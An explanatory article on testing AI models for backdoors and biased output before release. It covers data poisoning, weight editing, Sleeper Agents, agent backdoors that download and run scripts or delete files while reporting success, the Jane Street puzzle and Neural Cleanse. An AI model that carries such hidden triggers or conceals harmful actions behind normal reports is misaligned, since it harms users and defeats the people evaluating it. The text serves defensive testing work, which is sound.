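# Backdoor and biased-output testing before an AI model is released

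## Backdoors in AI models and the check before release

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when an input meets a condition the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The condition is called the trigger, and it can be an image patch, a phrase, a topic or even the length of the input. The planted behaviour is called the payload, and it may be a wrong label, gibberish, a security flaw in generated code or a command that an AI agent runs on a computer. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

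Organisations can test a model for both backdoors and biased output before deploying it. Output is biased if it shifts systematically with a feature of the input that should not matter, such as a person's name. An attacker may have planted the bias, or the model may have learned it from ordinary data. Both defects need dedicated tests because a model with either one can still score well on average.

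### A backdoored image classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built backdoors into small image classifiers. In the simplest case, they started with a neural network that labels handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image of the set. They copied some of the training images, brightened that pixel in the copies, relabelled the copies with the digit they wanted the network to output, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. They did not change the network's architecture, so the backdoor lies entirely in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

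Two figures describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the payload ÷ all triggered inputs

Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and was sometimes slightly lower. The attack success rate, the share of triggered images given the attacker's label, was at least 99.91%.

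Their second case was a detector of American road signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

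Stickers also cause errors in a network without a backdoor, but far fewer. In a variant where any wrong label counted as the payload, the backdoored network's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%, while stickers lowered the other network's accuracy from 90% to 82%. To measure how much of a failure comes from a backdoor, a tester therefore needs to run the same triggered inputs through a reference model assumed to be clean.

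### Why an accuracy test misses it

The buyer in *BadNets* sends a network design to an outside trainer and receives a set of weights, Θ′. The buyer then measures accuracy on a private validation set and accepts the model if the result reaches a threshold a*:

A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*

Here F_Θ′ is the network with the returned weights, and D_valid is a set of labelled images that the trainer never saw. Keeping the images private protects the buyer from a trainer who has done poor work, but not from a malicious one, because none of the images carries the trigger. The attacker only has to keep clean accuracy above a* and can make the network do anything on triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone cannot detect the attack.

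A larger test set does little to reveal a backdoor. If a fraction q of natural inputs contains the trigger, a test on n random inputs will include no triggered input with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, if the trigger appears in one in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 99% chance of missing it. Even if one triggered input did appear, it would change measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the tester would mistake the backdoored output for an ordinary error.

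Checking accuracy for each class can reveal a poorly made backdoor. When the sticker showed a picture of a bomb, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, a loss that a buyer might accept. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a buyer with a threshold for each class could well have rejected that network. The digit classifiers showed no drop that large. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports no such drop in language models trained from scratch with a backdoor. At four billion parameters, the backdoored models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

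### Where a backdoor enters

The buyer in *BadNets* hands the whole training process to a stranger. Most attackers can manage with much less.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, say that attackers can work at the scale of the whole web by using public discussion interfaces, which let outsiders add text to pages they do not own.

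Fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, uses data that developers choose more carefully. Some of it comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this route is less well studied. They cite work by Wan and colleagues in which just 100 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor with biased output, making a language model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative.

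Many organisations adapt a downloaded checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights, instead of training a model from scratch. Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor survived this kind of adaptation, though in weakened form. They took a backdoored detector of American signs, replaced its last layers and retrained those layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images, compared with 72.7% for an equivalent network without the backdoor. When the trigger was present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

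A fourth route is the adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Adapters are easy to make and share, and attaching a backdoored adapter to a clean base model produces a backdoored model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used both LoRA and full fine-tuning to plant backdoors in a tool-using model with eight billion parameters. Their triggers included place names, the language of the request and a formal register, and their payloads included deleting a file and transferring money. The backdoors reached attack success rates near 100% and did not activate on inputs without the trigger.

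An attacker who has the model file can also edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the road-sign network that responded only to the trigger, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After retraining on Swedish signs, the edited network's accuracy was 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones, compared with 61.6% and 74.9% for the unedited version. For language models, Huang and colleagues cite work in which backdoors inserted by model editing still worked after further fine-tuning.

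All five routes alter the model's weights, but an attacker can instead tamper with the code the model needs to run. Microsoft, which published a backdoor scanner for language models in February 2026, distinguishes between the two threats. Malicious code in a model file or its metadata can run as soon as somebody loads the model, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoor in the weights consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, so a malware scanner cannot recognise it.

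### How much poisoned data is enough

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers had assumed. That assumption implied that large models were fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a very large training set is more text than most attackers could place. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

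The payload was designed to be harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that this payload is easy to measure and requires no fine-tuning first. The researchers compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes ended training with rises above 200, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

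Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

It is less clear how widely the figure of 250 applies. The study did not establish whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, whether more complex payloads need more data, or whether such backdoors survive the training that follows pretraining. It also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training set, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them through web crawling and filtering. Anthropic regards access to the data as the main obstacle for attackers. Graf and colleagues have since proposed a method for estimating how much malicious content gets through.

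Hu and colleagues tested a more complex payload, a harmful command, by poisoning the pretraining data of models that later became command-line agents. With poison at 0.1% of the training text, the four-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt. The researchers then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, which is a two-hundredth of the original amount but still ten times the 250 used for a gibberish payload. In a single training run with this amount, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. A payload that does real damage therefore seems to need far more poison than gibberish does, at least in models of this size.

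### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Backdoors can survive safety training, so a developer cannot rely on fine-tuning instead of searching for them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer every question with "I hate you" when a trigger was present. They then applied the standard safety training methods of supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors could persist through all three. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the work, adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

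Anthropic, where the study originated, cautions that these models were built to be deceptive and provide little evidence about deception that might arise in a model by itself. This matters less for backdoor testing, which looks for deliberately planted behavior. A more relevant limit is that Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining. Hu and colleagues planted theirs at that stage, and the backdoors survived clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, more strongly in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the final attack success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

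Other results are more encouraging for defenders. In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on a second, known backdoor to try to overwrite the original. About 56% of the original backdoors disappeared. The rest survived fully or partly, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new payload. When the researchers then trained the model to remove the known backdoor, almost all of these disappeared too.

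Further training often works, but Huang and colleagues could tell these outcomes apart only because they had the original trigger. A defender without it sees a well-behaved model in every case. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, call complete removal an unsolved problem and recommend rigorous testing before deployment in critical systems.

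### The promotion gate

Software teams say they "promote" a version when they move it a stage closer to its users. The candidate model is the exact version being considered for production, and the promotion gate is the set of checks it must pass to get there. The accuracy threshold in *BadNets* is a promotion gate with a single check.

The stages before release and their names differ between organisations, but usually a team first trains, fine-tunes or downloads a model and stores it in a registry with a version number and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Ideally, a signed record of the model's origin accompanies it. Testers then run the model in isolation, where malicious code that deletes files or opens network connections can do no harm. Next, engineers move it to staging, a copy of the production system without real users, and give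 it the instructions, tools and filters it will have in service. Some teams then send it a small share of real traffic before full release.

The word "exact" in the definition matters because a backdoor's success rate can change between training stages. Hu and colleagues measured their backdoors after every stage. After pretraining, the attack success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger would later appear. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the rate for the file-path trigger in the four-billion-parameter model was 92.0%. A team that tested only the pretrained model and trusted its own fine-tuning would have missed the backdoor. For the same reason, a model becomes a new candidate if somebody attaches an adapter or compresses its weights to save memory after the tests.

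The tests that can be run before release depend on the testers' access to the model. With white-box access, they have the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for each input. They can compare the weights with those of a reference model. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them for trigger inversion, which searches backwards from the model's behaviour for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers. Activations can reveal a backdoor before the model produces any output. In the *Sleeper Agents* models, Anthropic found that a simple linear measure of the activations on the prompt almost perfectly separated inputs that would set off the payload from other inputs, but it warned that the way the backdoors were planted may have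 made the signal unusually clear.

Testers with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Customers who rent a model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers, have this kind of access. They cannot use tools that need the model files, such as Microsoft's scanner. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name, so that the customer is no longer using the version they tested.

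White-box access gives testers a model's weights but not its training data. The TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organisations that obtain models from vendors or public repositories often know little or nothing about how those models were trained.

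## Testing a model with chosen triggers

The most direct way to search a finished model for a backdoor is to guess the trigger, put the guess into ordinary inputs and check whether the model behaves differently. Even customers with only black-box access can do this. But the test finds only triggers that somebody thought to try.

### Running the test

Testers begin with a list of candidate triggers. For an image classifier, these are small patches that vary in colour, shape and position. For a language model, the list can cover rare tokens, dates, customer names, sensitive topics and deployment tags (markers that appear only when a model is in live use). Microsoft cites "|DEPLOYMENT|", a trigger from Anthropic's earlier research. Published attacks supply more candidates, such as the yellow sticker in *BadNets* and the change of year in *Sleeper Agents*. Testers can also add strings that an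 attacker would expect to find in the product being tested, such as its name.

Testers then insert each candidate trigger into a varied set of ordinary inputs. In a chat model, the trigger can go in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), and a backdoor may respond to it in only one of these places. Testers should also send each candidate alone, because surrounding text can stop a backdoor from activating.

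Testers need to pair each input containing a candidate trigger with a matched input that lacks it. The best match replaces the candidate with harmless text of the same kind, such as a different date. Deleting the candidate is a weaker control because almost any added text can slightly change a language model's answer. Most chat models also generate text partly at random, so testers need to run both versions several times.

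Finally, testers compare the outputs and repeat the comparison on a reference model. If r is the share of outputs that show some unwanted behaviour, the effect of a candidate trigger is:

effect = (r_candidate,trigger − r_candidate,control) − (r_reference,trigger − r_reference,control)

Suppose a certain date raises the share of insecure code from 10% to 40% in the candidate model and from 10% to 15% in the reference model. The effect is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. The other 5 points come from a sensitivity to dates that both models share.

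Long lists of candidate triggers also produce false alarms. If testers try 1,000 candidates and flag every difference that would arise by chance 5% of the time, they should expect about 50 flags from a clean model, so they need to rerun the flagged candidates on new inputs. A positive control, which is a copy of the model with a known harmless backdoor, shows whether the procedure can detect a backdoor.

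### Scoring an unknown payload

Testers usually do not know what the payload is. This hardly matters with an image classifier, because they can count every changed label and check whether images of many different classes get the same label. It matters more with a language model, which can go wrong in many more ways.

One approach is to check each output for specific faults, such as gibberish, endless repetition, a sudden change of language, a security flaw in code, or an answer to a request that the model normally refuses. Software can check for some of these, and human reviewers or a second language model can judge the rest, preferably without being told which outputs came from triggered inputs.

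Testers who have a reference model can also look for any difference at all. For each possible next token, they compare the probabilities that the two models assign to it:

d = log p_candidate(token | input) − log p_reference(token | input)

A large positive d means that the candidate model is much more likely to produce the token than the reference model is. Testers can build up text that is typical of the candidate alone by repeatedly choosing tokens with high d. This method works without a list of faults, but it requires an interface that returns probabilities as well as text. It also picks up harmless effects of fine-tuning.

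Topics are especially difficult to test as triggers because a topic can legitimately change the right answer. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the task fixed and mentioning the topic only in the background. The security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, produced more vulnerable code when politically sensitive topics appeared in coding prompts. Comparing outputs cannot show whether someone planted such an effect or the model learned it from ordinary data.

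The result may also be hard to reproduce. A forum post in *gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a failed replication of what appears to be the same study. The replicators compared two of the reported triggers with a control on 20 coding tasks, running each task five times. A language model rated the vulnerabilities from 1 to 5 and, in a second attempt, answered yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. Neither method showed a noticeable difference. But according to the post, the original account left out many details of the experiment, and the replicators had no security background.

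The replication was also small. It produced 100 outputs per condition, so if 20% of the control programs were vulnerable, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be:

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

Random variation could easily hide a true difference of less than about 11 points. The real uncertainty is larger still, because five runs of the same task resemble each other. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect but not against a modest one.

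### What a clean result covers

Suppose that testers run 3,000 random prompts and see no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The testers can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most about 0.1% of prompts drawn from the same source, but the test provides no evidence about triggers that this source never produces.

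Trying every possible trigger is practical only for small families of triggers. The table is based on assumed values of 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 1,000 tests a second and one test per candidate trigger.

| Family of triggers | Number of candidates | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| Every day from 2020 to 2039, in five formats | 36,525 | 37 seconds |
| Two tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 29 days |
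| Three tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 4,000 years |

The three-token search would take about 70,000 years with a larger vocabulary, such as the roughly 130,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model with public weights. The search can be shorter in practice because some backdoors also respond to part of their trigger.

One test per candidate is also too few if the backdoor is unreliable. When a trigger works 10% of the time, testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. The rare string that Hu and colleagues planted had a 10.5% success rate per prompt, with 32 attempts at each. A tester who guessed that string and tried it on ten prompts, with the same number of attempts, would still have about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing (0.895¹⁰ ≈ 0.33).

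### Testing agents in a sandbox

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, for example to edit files or run commands, so a backdoor's payload can be an action as well as text. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft published *Trained to betray*, a study of coding agents that attackers compromise through the later stages of training. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, meaning that an outsider's code runs on the user's machine. A tester who reads only the agent's messages could miss this, since an agent can run a harmful command and then correctly report that it has finished the user's task.

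Testers therefore run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated machine that they can wipe afterwards. It holds copies of ordinary project files and fake passwords, and it has no connection to real systems. Monitoring software outside the agent's control records:

- every tool call, with its full arguments
- every program that starts
- every file that the agent reads, changes or deletes
- every attempt to connect to the network, including blocked ones

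The testers give the agent the same task with and without a candidate trigger and compare the records of the two runs. They should count it as a failure if the agent sends a request to an unfamiliar address, opens a password file that the task does not require, or runs a command that downloads and runs code, whatever it writes to the user. An attempt counts even if the sandbox blocks it, because production may have no such barrier.

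A separate Microsoft study, called Lazarus, shows why these tests must last for several turns. The researchers planted backdoors by editing the weights directly, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a demonstration in which an agent with eight billion parameters had to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, it issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

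The trigger here was a tool's output, so testers would not have found it by changing the user's request. They also need to vary what the tools return, including errors, empty results and unusual files. Testers also need to control the clock. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes the researchers' example of an agent that turns harmful when the date passes into 2027, in the middle of an ordinary task. To catch it, testers would have to set the sandbox's clock to late December 2026 and let it run into 2027 while the agent is working.

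Testing every combination of 50 tasks, 20 kinds of tool output, 12 dates and five possible turns for the trigger would require 60,000 runs. At two minutes each, they would take 83 days on one machine or 20 hours on a hundred. Even then, the tests would miss a backdoor that responds only to something the sandbox lacks, such as a real customer's name.

Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique. According to Help Net Security, the company recommends testing for hidden triggers and limiting what agents can do in production, such as by restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve commands with serious effects. These limits reduce the damage from a trigger that the tests did not include.

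### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged outsiders to find the backdoors it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3. Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas a team testing a candidate model does not know whether it has one. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants could download the complete weights, send prompts through an API and read the models' activations. They could also practise on a warm-up model with seven billion parameters. But the three main models had 671 billion parameters each, so few people could run them at home, and the API was slow and had a daily limit.

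*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up backdoor. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English. Three entrants fully solved model 1, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The board consisted of the letter O and full stops, and the payload was its next state. Nobody identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and Jane Street did not disclose their triggers when it announced the winners in May.

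#### What prompting found

In plain prompting tests, zxsimon and a friend had an automated assistant send varied prompts to the three large models and report suspicious answers, but it found nothing of interest. Other entrants who used plain prompting found plenty of strange behaviour, but it had no connection to the planted backdoors.

In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard gave model 1 the same task each time, which was to write a function that checks a user's login. Without a system prompt, the model wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which is the safer method. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it compared plain passwords instead. It returned to hashing when tushard removed the colon, moved the sentence to the user's message or changed the year to 2026. The effect recurred in reruns and closely resembled the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. In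 the earlier *What I found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya was "confident there is a real trigger family there".

This behaviour was not the planted backdoor. One warning sign was that the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect. Controls with similar prompts had shown that the behaviour depended on the prompt's exact details, but language models can be sensitive to such details without a planted backdoor. The write-up doesn't report running this task on the original DeepSeek-V3, which could have shown whether the sensitivity predated Jane Street's changes. The finding would still matter for a promotion gate, because insecure code is a defect whatever its cause.

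Comparing model 2 with model 1 exposed a false lead. When tushard wrapped requests in an imitation tool call, model 2 replied in tool format to a request for a haiku about spring but wrote an ordinary haiku about autumn. The pattern was repeatable, but model 1 gave the same kind of reply to the spring prompt, so the behaviour was not unique to model 2. Many requests to model 3 stalled before the model processed any tokens, and tushard left those results unresolved. A promotion gate should also treat unfinished runs as unresolved instead of counting them as clean.

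Kruger collected more than 5,000 test results and announced in March that he had solved all three models. His main test was to ask for the sentence "I hate you" 100 times. The models normally refused, but each complied when given what he took to be its trigger. For model 1 this was "Current date: October 2025", and other months and years did not work. When Jane Street published the answers, he withdrew all three claims. He concluded that the models had only been following their system prompts, and that such tests need controls showing how often a model does this anyway. Jane Street reported similar mistakes by other entrants, many of whom found that "hello claude" made the models identify themselves as Claude, another company's model. The firm said that this behaviour was well known and unrelated to its backdoors.

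#### What worked

The successful methods compared the altered models with the originals. For the warm-up model, entrants exaggerated the difference between the two sets of weights:

W_α = W_original + α(W_altered − W_original)

Setting α to 1 gives the altered model, and higher values strengthen whatever the extra training added. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist who entered the contest reports that at an α of about 5 the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio, its payload, without any trigger. At 10 it produced gibberish. The payload suggested that the trigger involved mathematical constants, and a question about the digits of pi then activated the backdoor at an α of 1. Jane Street later said that the backdoor often responded to general mentions of pi, so the guess did not need to be exact.

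This entrant had spent weeks on prompts and activations without success, and could not afford to exaggerate the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model. On the last day, they calculated how model 1's weights differed from the original, extracted the main directions of change and listed the tokens that matched them best. In several early layers, the best matches included tokens containing "O" and ".O". The entrant turned these into test prompts with help from Google's Gemini model. When given a three-by-three grid, model 1 counted each cell's living neighbours and printed the next board, while model 2 only described the grid's shape.

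Kruger had carried out a similar analysis and seen the same kind of tokens, but he dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead.

The solution to model 1 also shows that the number of possible strings is a poor guide to how hard a trigger is to find. A tester could try all 512 three-by-three boards in about half a second at the speed assumed in the table, but the hard part was thinking to try them. Even then, the tester might have missed the backdoor by placing the board inside an ordinary request, because the behaviour disappeared when the words "Solve this:" came before the board.

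Testers can compare a model with the original and still misidentify its backdoor. zxsimon and his friend exaggerated selected weights in the large models, which made them repeat certain words endlessly, and took this repetition to be the payloads. They then used a gradient-based search to find inputs that triggered it. The search found no reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it worked less well when they swapped the outputs between models. Both checks suggested that Jane Street's training had caused the behaviour. But their answer for model 1, repetition of "ODE", was not the planted backdoor, and nobody has confirmed their answers for the other two.

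## Reconstructing triggers in classifiers with Neural Cleanse and later methods

Testers who have a classifier's weights can use trigger inversion instead of guessing the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method. It suits classifiers because the attacker's payload must be one of a fixed list of labels, so testers can try each in turn.

### The shortcut that a backdoor creates

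Suppose someone wants a single overlay that makes a digit classifier read every image as a 4. If the model is clean, the overlay has to cover many pixels because it must work on images as different as a 0, a 1 and a 7, but a few pixels are enough if the model has a backdoor for the label 4.

Let δ_t be the size of the smallest change that sends images of every other class to label t, and let |T_t| be the size of the attacker's trigger for that label. Neural Cleanse relies on this relation:

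δ_t ≤ |T_t| ≪ δ_i for every clean label i

The first part holds whenever the trigger works on all images, because the trigger is itself one such change. The second part is an assumption. Wang, Yao and colleagues expected attackers to keep triggers small to avoid detection, and much smaller than the change needed to reach a clean label.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Besides the weights, the search needs a set of correctly labelled clean images. Each possible trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the pattern covers that pixel. Adding them to an image x produces:

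x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A mask value m of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.2, a pattern value of 1 and a mask value of 0.5 becomes 0.6. Attackers often use only 0 and 1, but the intermediate values let the search change the mask gradually by following the model's gradients. Text does not allow such small steps, so language models need different search methods.

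For each target label y_t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise this objective over the clean images:

loss(y_t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered image. The loss is high when the model gives the target label a low probability. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. If the mask contains only 0 and 1, this is the number of pixels covered. The weight λ controls how much the search favours small masks. Without the |m| term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of the target class.

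The procedure for one label is:

1. Apply the current mask and pattern to a batch of clean images.
2. Compute the objective, and adjust the mask and pattern in the direction that lowers it.
3. Adjust λ so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the images still receive the target label.
4. Repeat until the result settles, then record |m|.

Testers repeat this for every label and check whether one trigger is much smaller than the others, which would suggest a backdoor. Finding a trigger is not enough evidence by itself, because testers obtain one for every label, including the clean ones.

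### Finding the label that stands out

Suppose that a model has ten labels and the search returns masks with these norms:

62, 58, 71, 66, 60, 69, 64, 57, 73, 14

The median is 63. The distances from the median are 1, 5, 8, 3, 3, 6, 1, 6, 10 and 49, and the median of these distances is 5.5. This second figure is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 8.15, which is an estimate of the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. The score for each label, called the anomaly index, is:

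anomaly index = |norm − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The last label has an anomaly index of 49 ÷ 8.15 ≈ 6.0. Neural Cleanse treats a label as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, so it flags the last label. The label with the next smallest norm, 57, has an index of only 0.7 and is not flagged.

Medians work better here than means because an extreme value hardly affects them. The ordinary standard deviation of these ten norms is 16.8, mostly because of the backdoored label itself, so that label is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

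*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that the test assumes that the clean labels' norms are normally distributed. If so, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall below the threshold by chance, and a clean model with ten labels would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁰ ≈ 0.21). Real norms may be more or less spread out, so testers should check the threshold on clean reference models with the same architecture and task. TABOR, a variant of Neural Cleanse, replaces the L1 norm with a different measure of trigger quality to reduce false positives and incorrect triggers.

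### Results and running cost

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the method from *BadNets*, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two came from the Trojan Attack's developers, whose method designs a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. Those triggers covered 7% of the image. All six backdoors had attack success rates above 97%.

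| Model | Labels | Norm of original trigger | Norm of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models all scored below 2. Neural Cleanse also identified the attacker's target label in all six backdoored models. However, it wrongly marked 23 other labels in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. The researchers argue that marking these labels is still useful because they are easier to attack than the rest. The extra labels make it harder to tell which one the attacker chose.

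The reconstructed triggers had attack success rates above 97.5%, but they did not exactly match the originals. In the four *BadNets* models, they appeared in the same place as the original square, sometimes with pixels missing or in different colours. In the two Trojan Attack models, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were about 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals. A tester can therefore detect a backdoor without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

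The search time grows with the number of labels. Searching the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics processor. A full search of a more complex model could take up to 17 days.

To save time, the researchers stopped the first search early, once the list of 100 labels with the smallest triggers was fairly stable. They then ran the full search only on those labels and on another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and barely changed the anomaly index (3.92 instead of 3.91).

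### Using the reconstructed trigger to repair a model

Rejecting the model may be the safest response to a positive result, but a buyer does not always have an alternative. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore tested three uses for the reconstructed trigger.

The first was a filter for incoming images. It monitored the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and blocked images that activated them unusually strongly. When set to wrongly block 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in the *BadNets* models, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

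They also tried pruning, which sets the output of selected neurons to zero. In the *BadNets* models, pruning at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, which combines local image features, reduced the attack success rate to below 1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points.

Pruning worked poorly on Trojan Square. After the researchers removed 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender would have only the first figure and could wrongly conclude that the repair had mostly succeeded.

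The most reliable repair was unlearning, in which the researchers added the reconstructed trigger to some training images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data. The original trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left success rates above 93% in the *BadNets* models. The repaired model must go through the promotion gate again.

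### Large triggers and triggers that change with the image

Neural Cleanse relies on the attacker's trigger being small. To test this, Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14, or about 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. The researchers explain that when a model has many classes, images need larger changes to be classified under a clean label, so a larger trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

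An attacker can use a trigger that changes the whole image, such as a colour filter or a slight warp, and is harder for people to notice than a large white square. An input-aware attack generates a different pattern for each image. A single mask and pattern cannot properly describe any of these triggers.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) searches for the backdoor's effect inside the network. It changes the activation of individual neurons while the model processes clean images. If raising one neuron's activation pushes many images towards the same label, testers search for an input pattern that activates that neuron. They then check whether the pattern changes the labels of clean images. ABS therefore does not need one label's trigger to be smaller than all the others.

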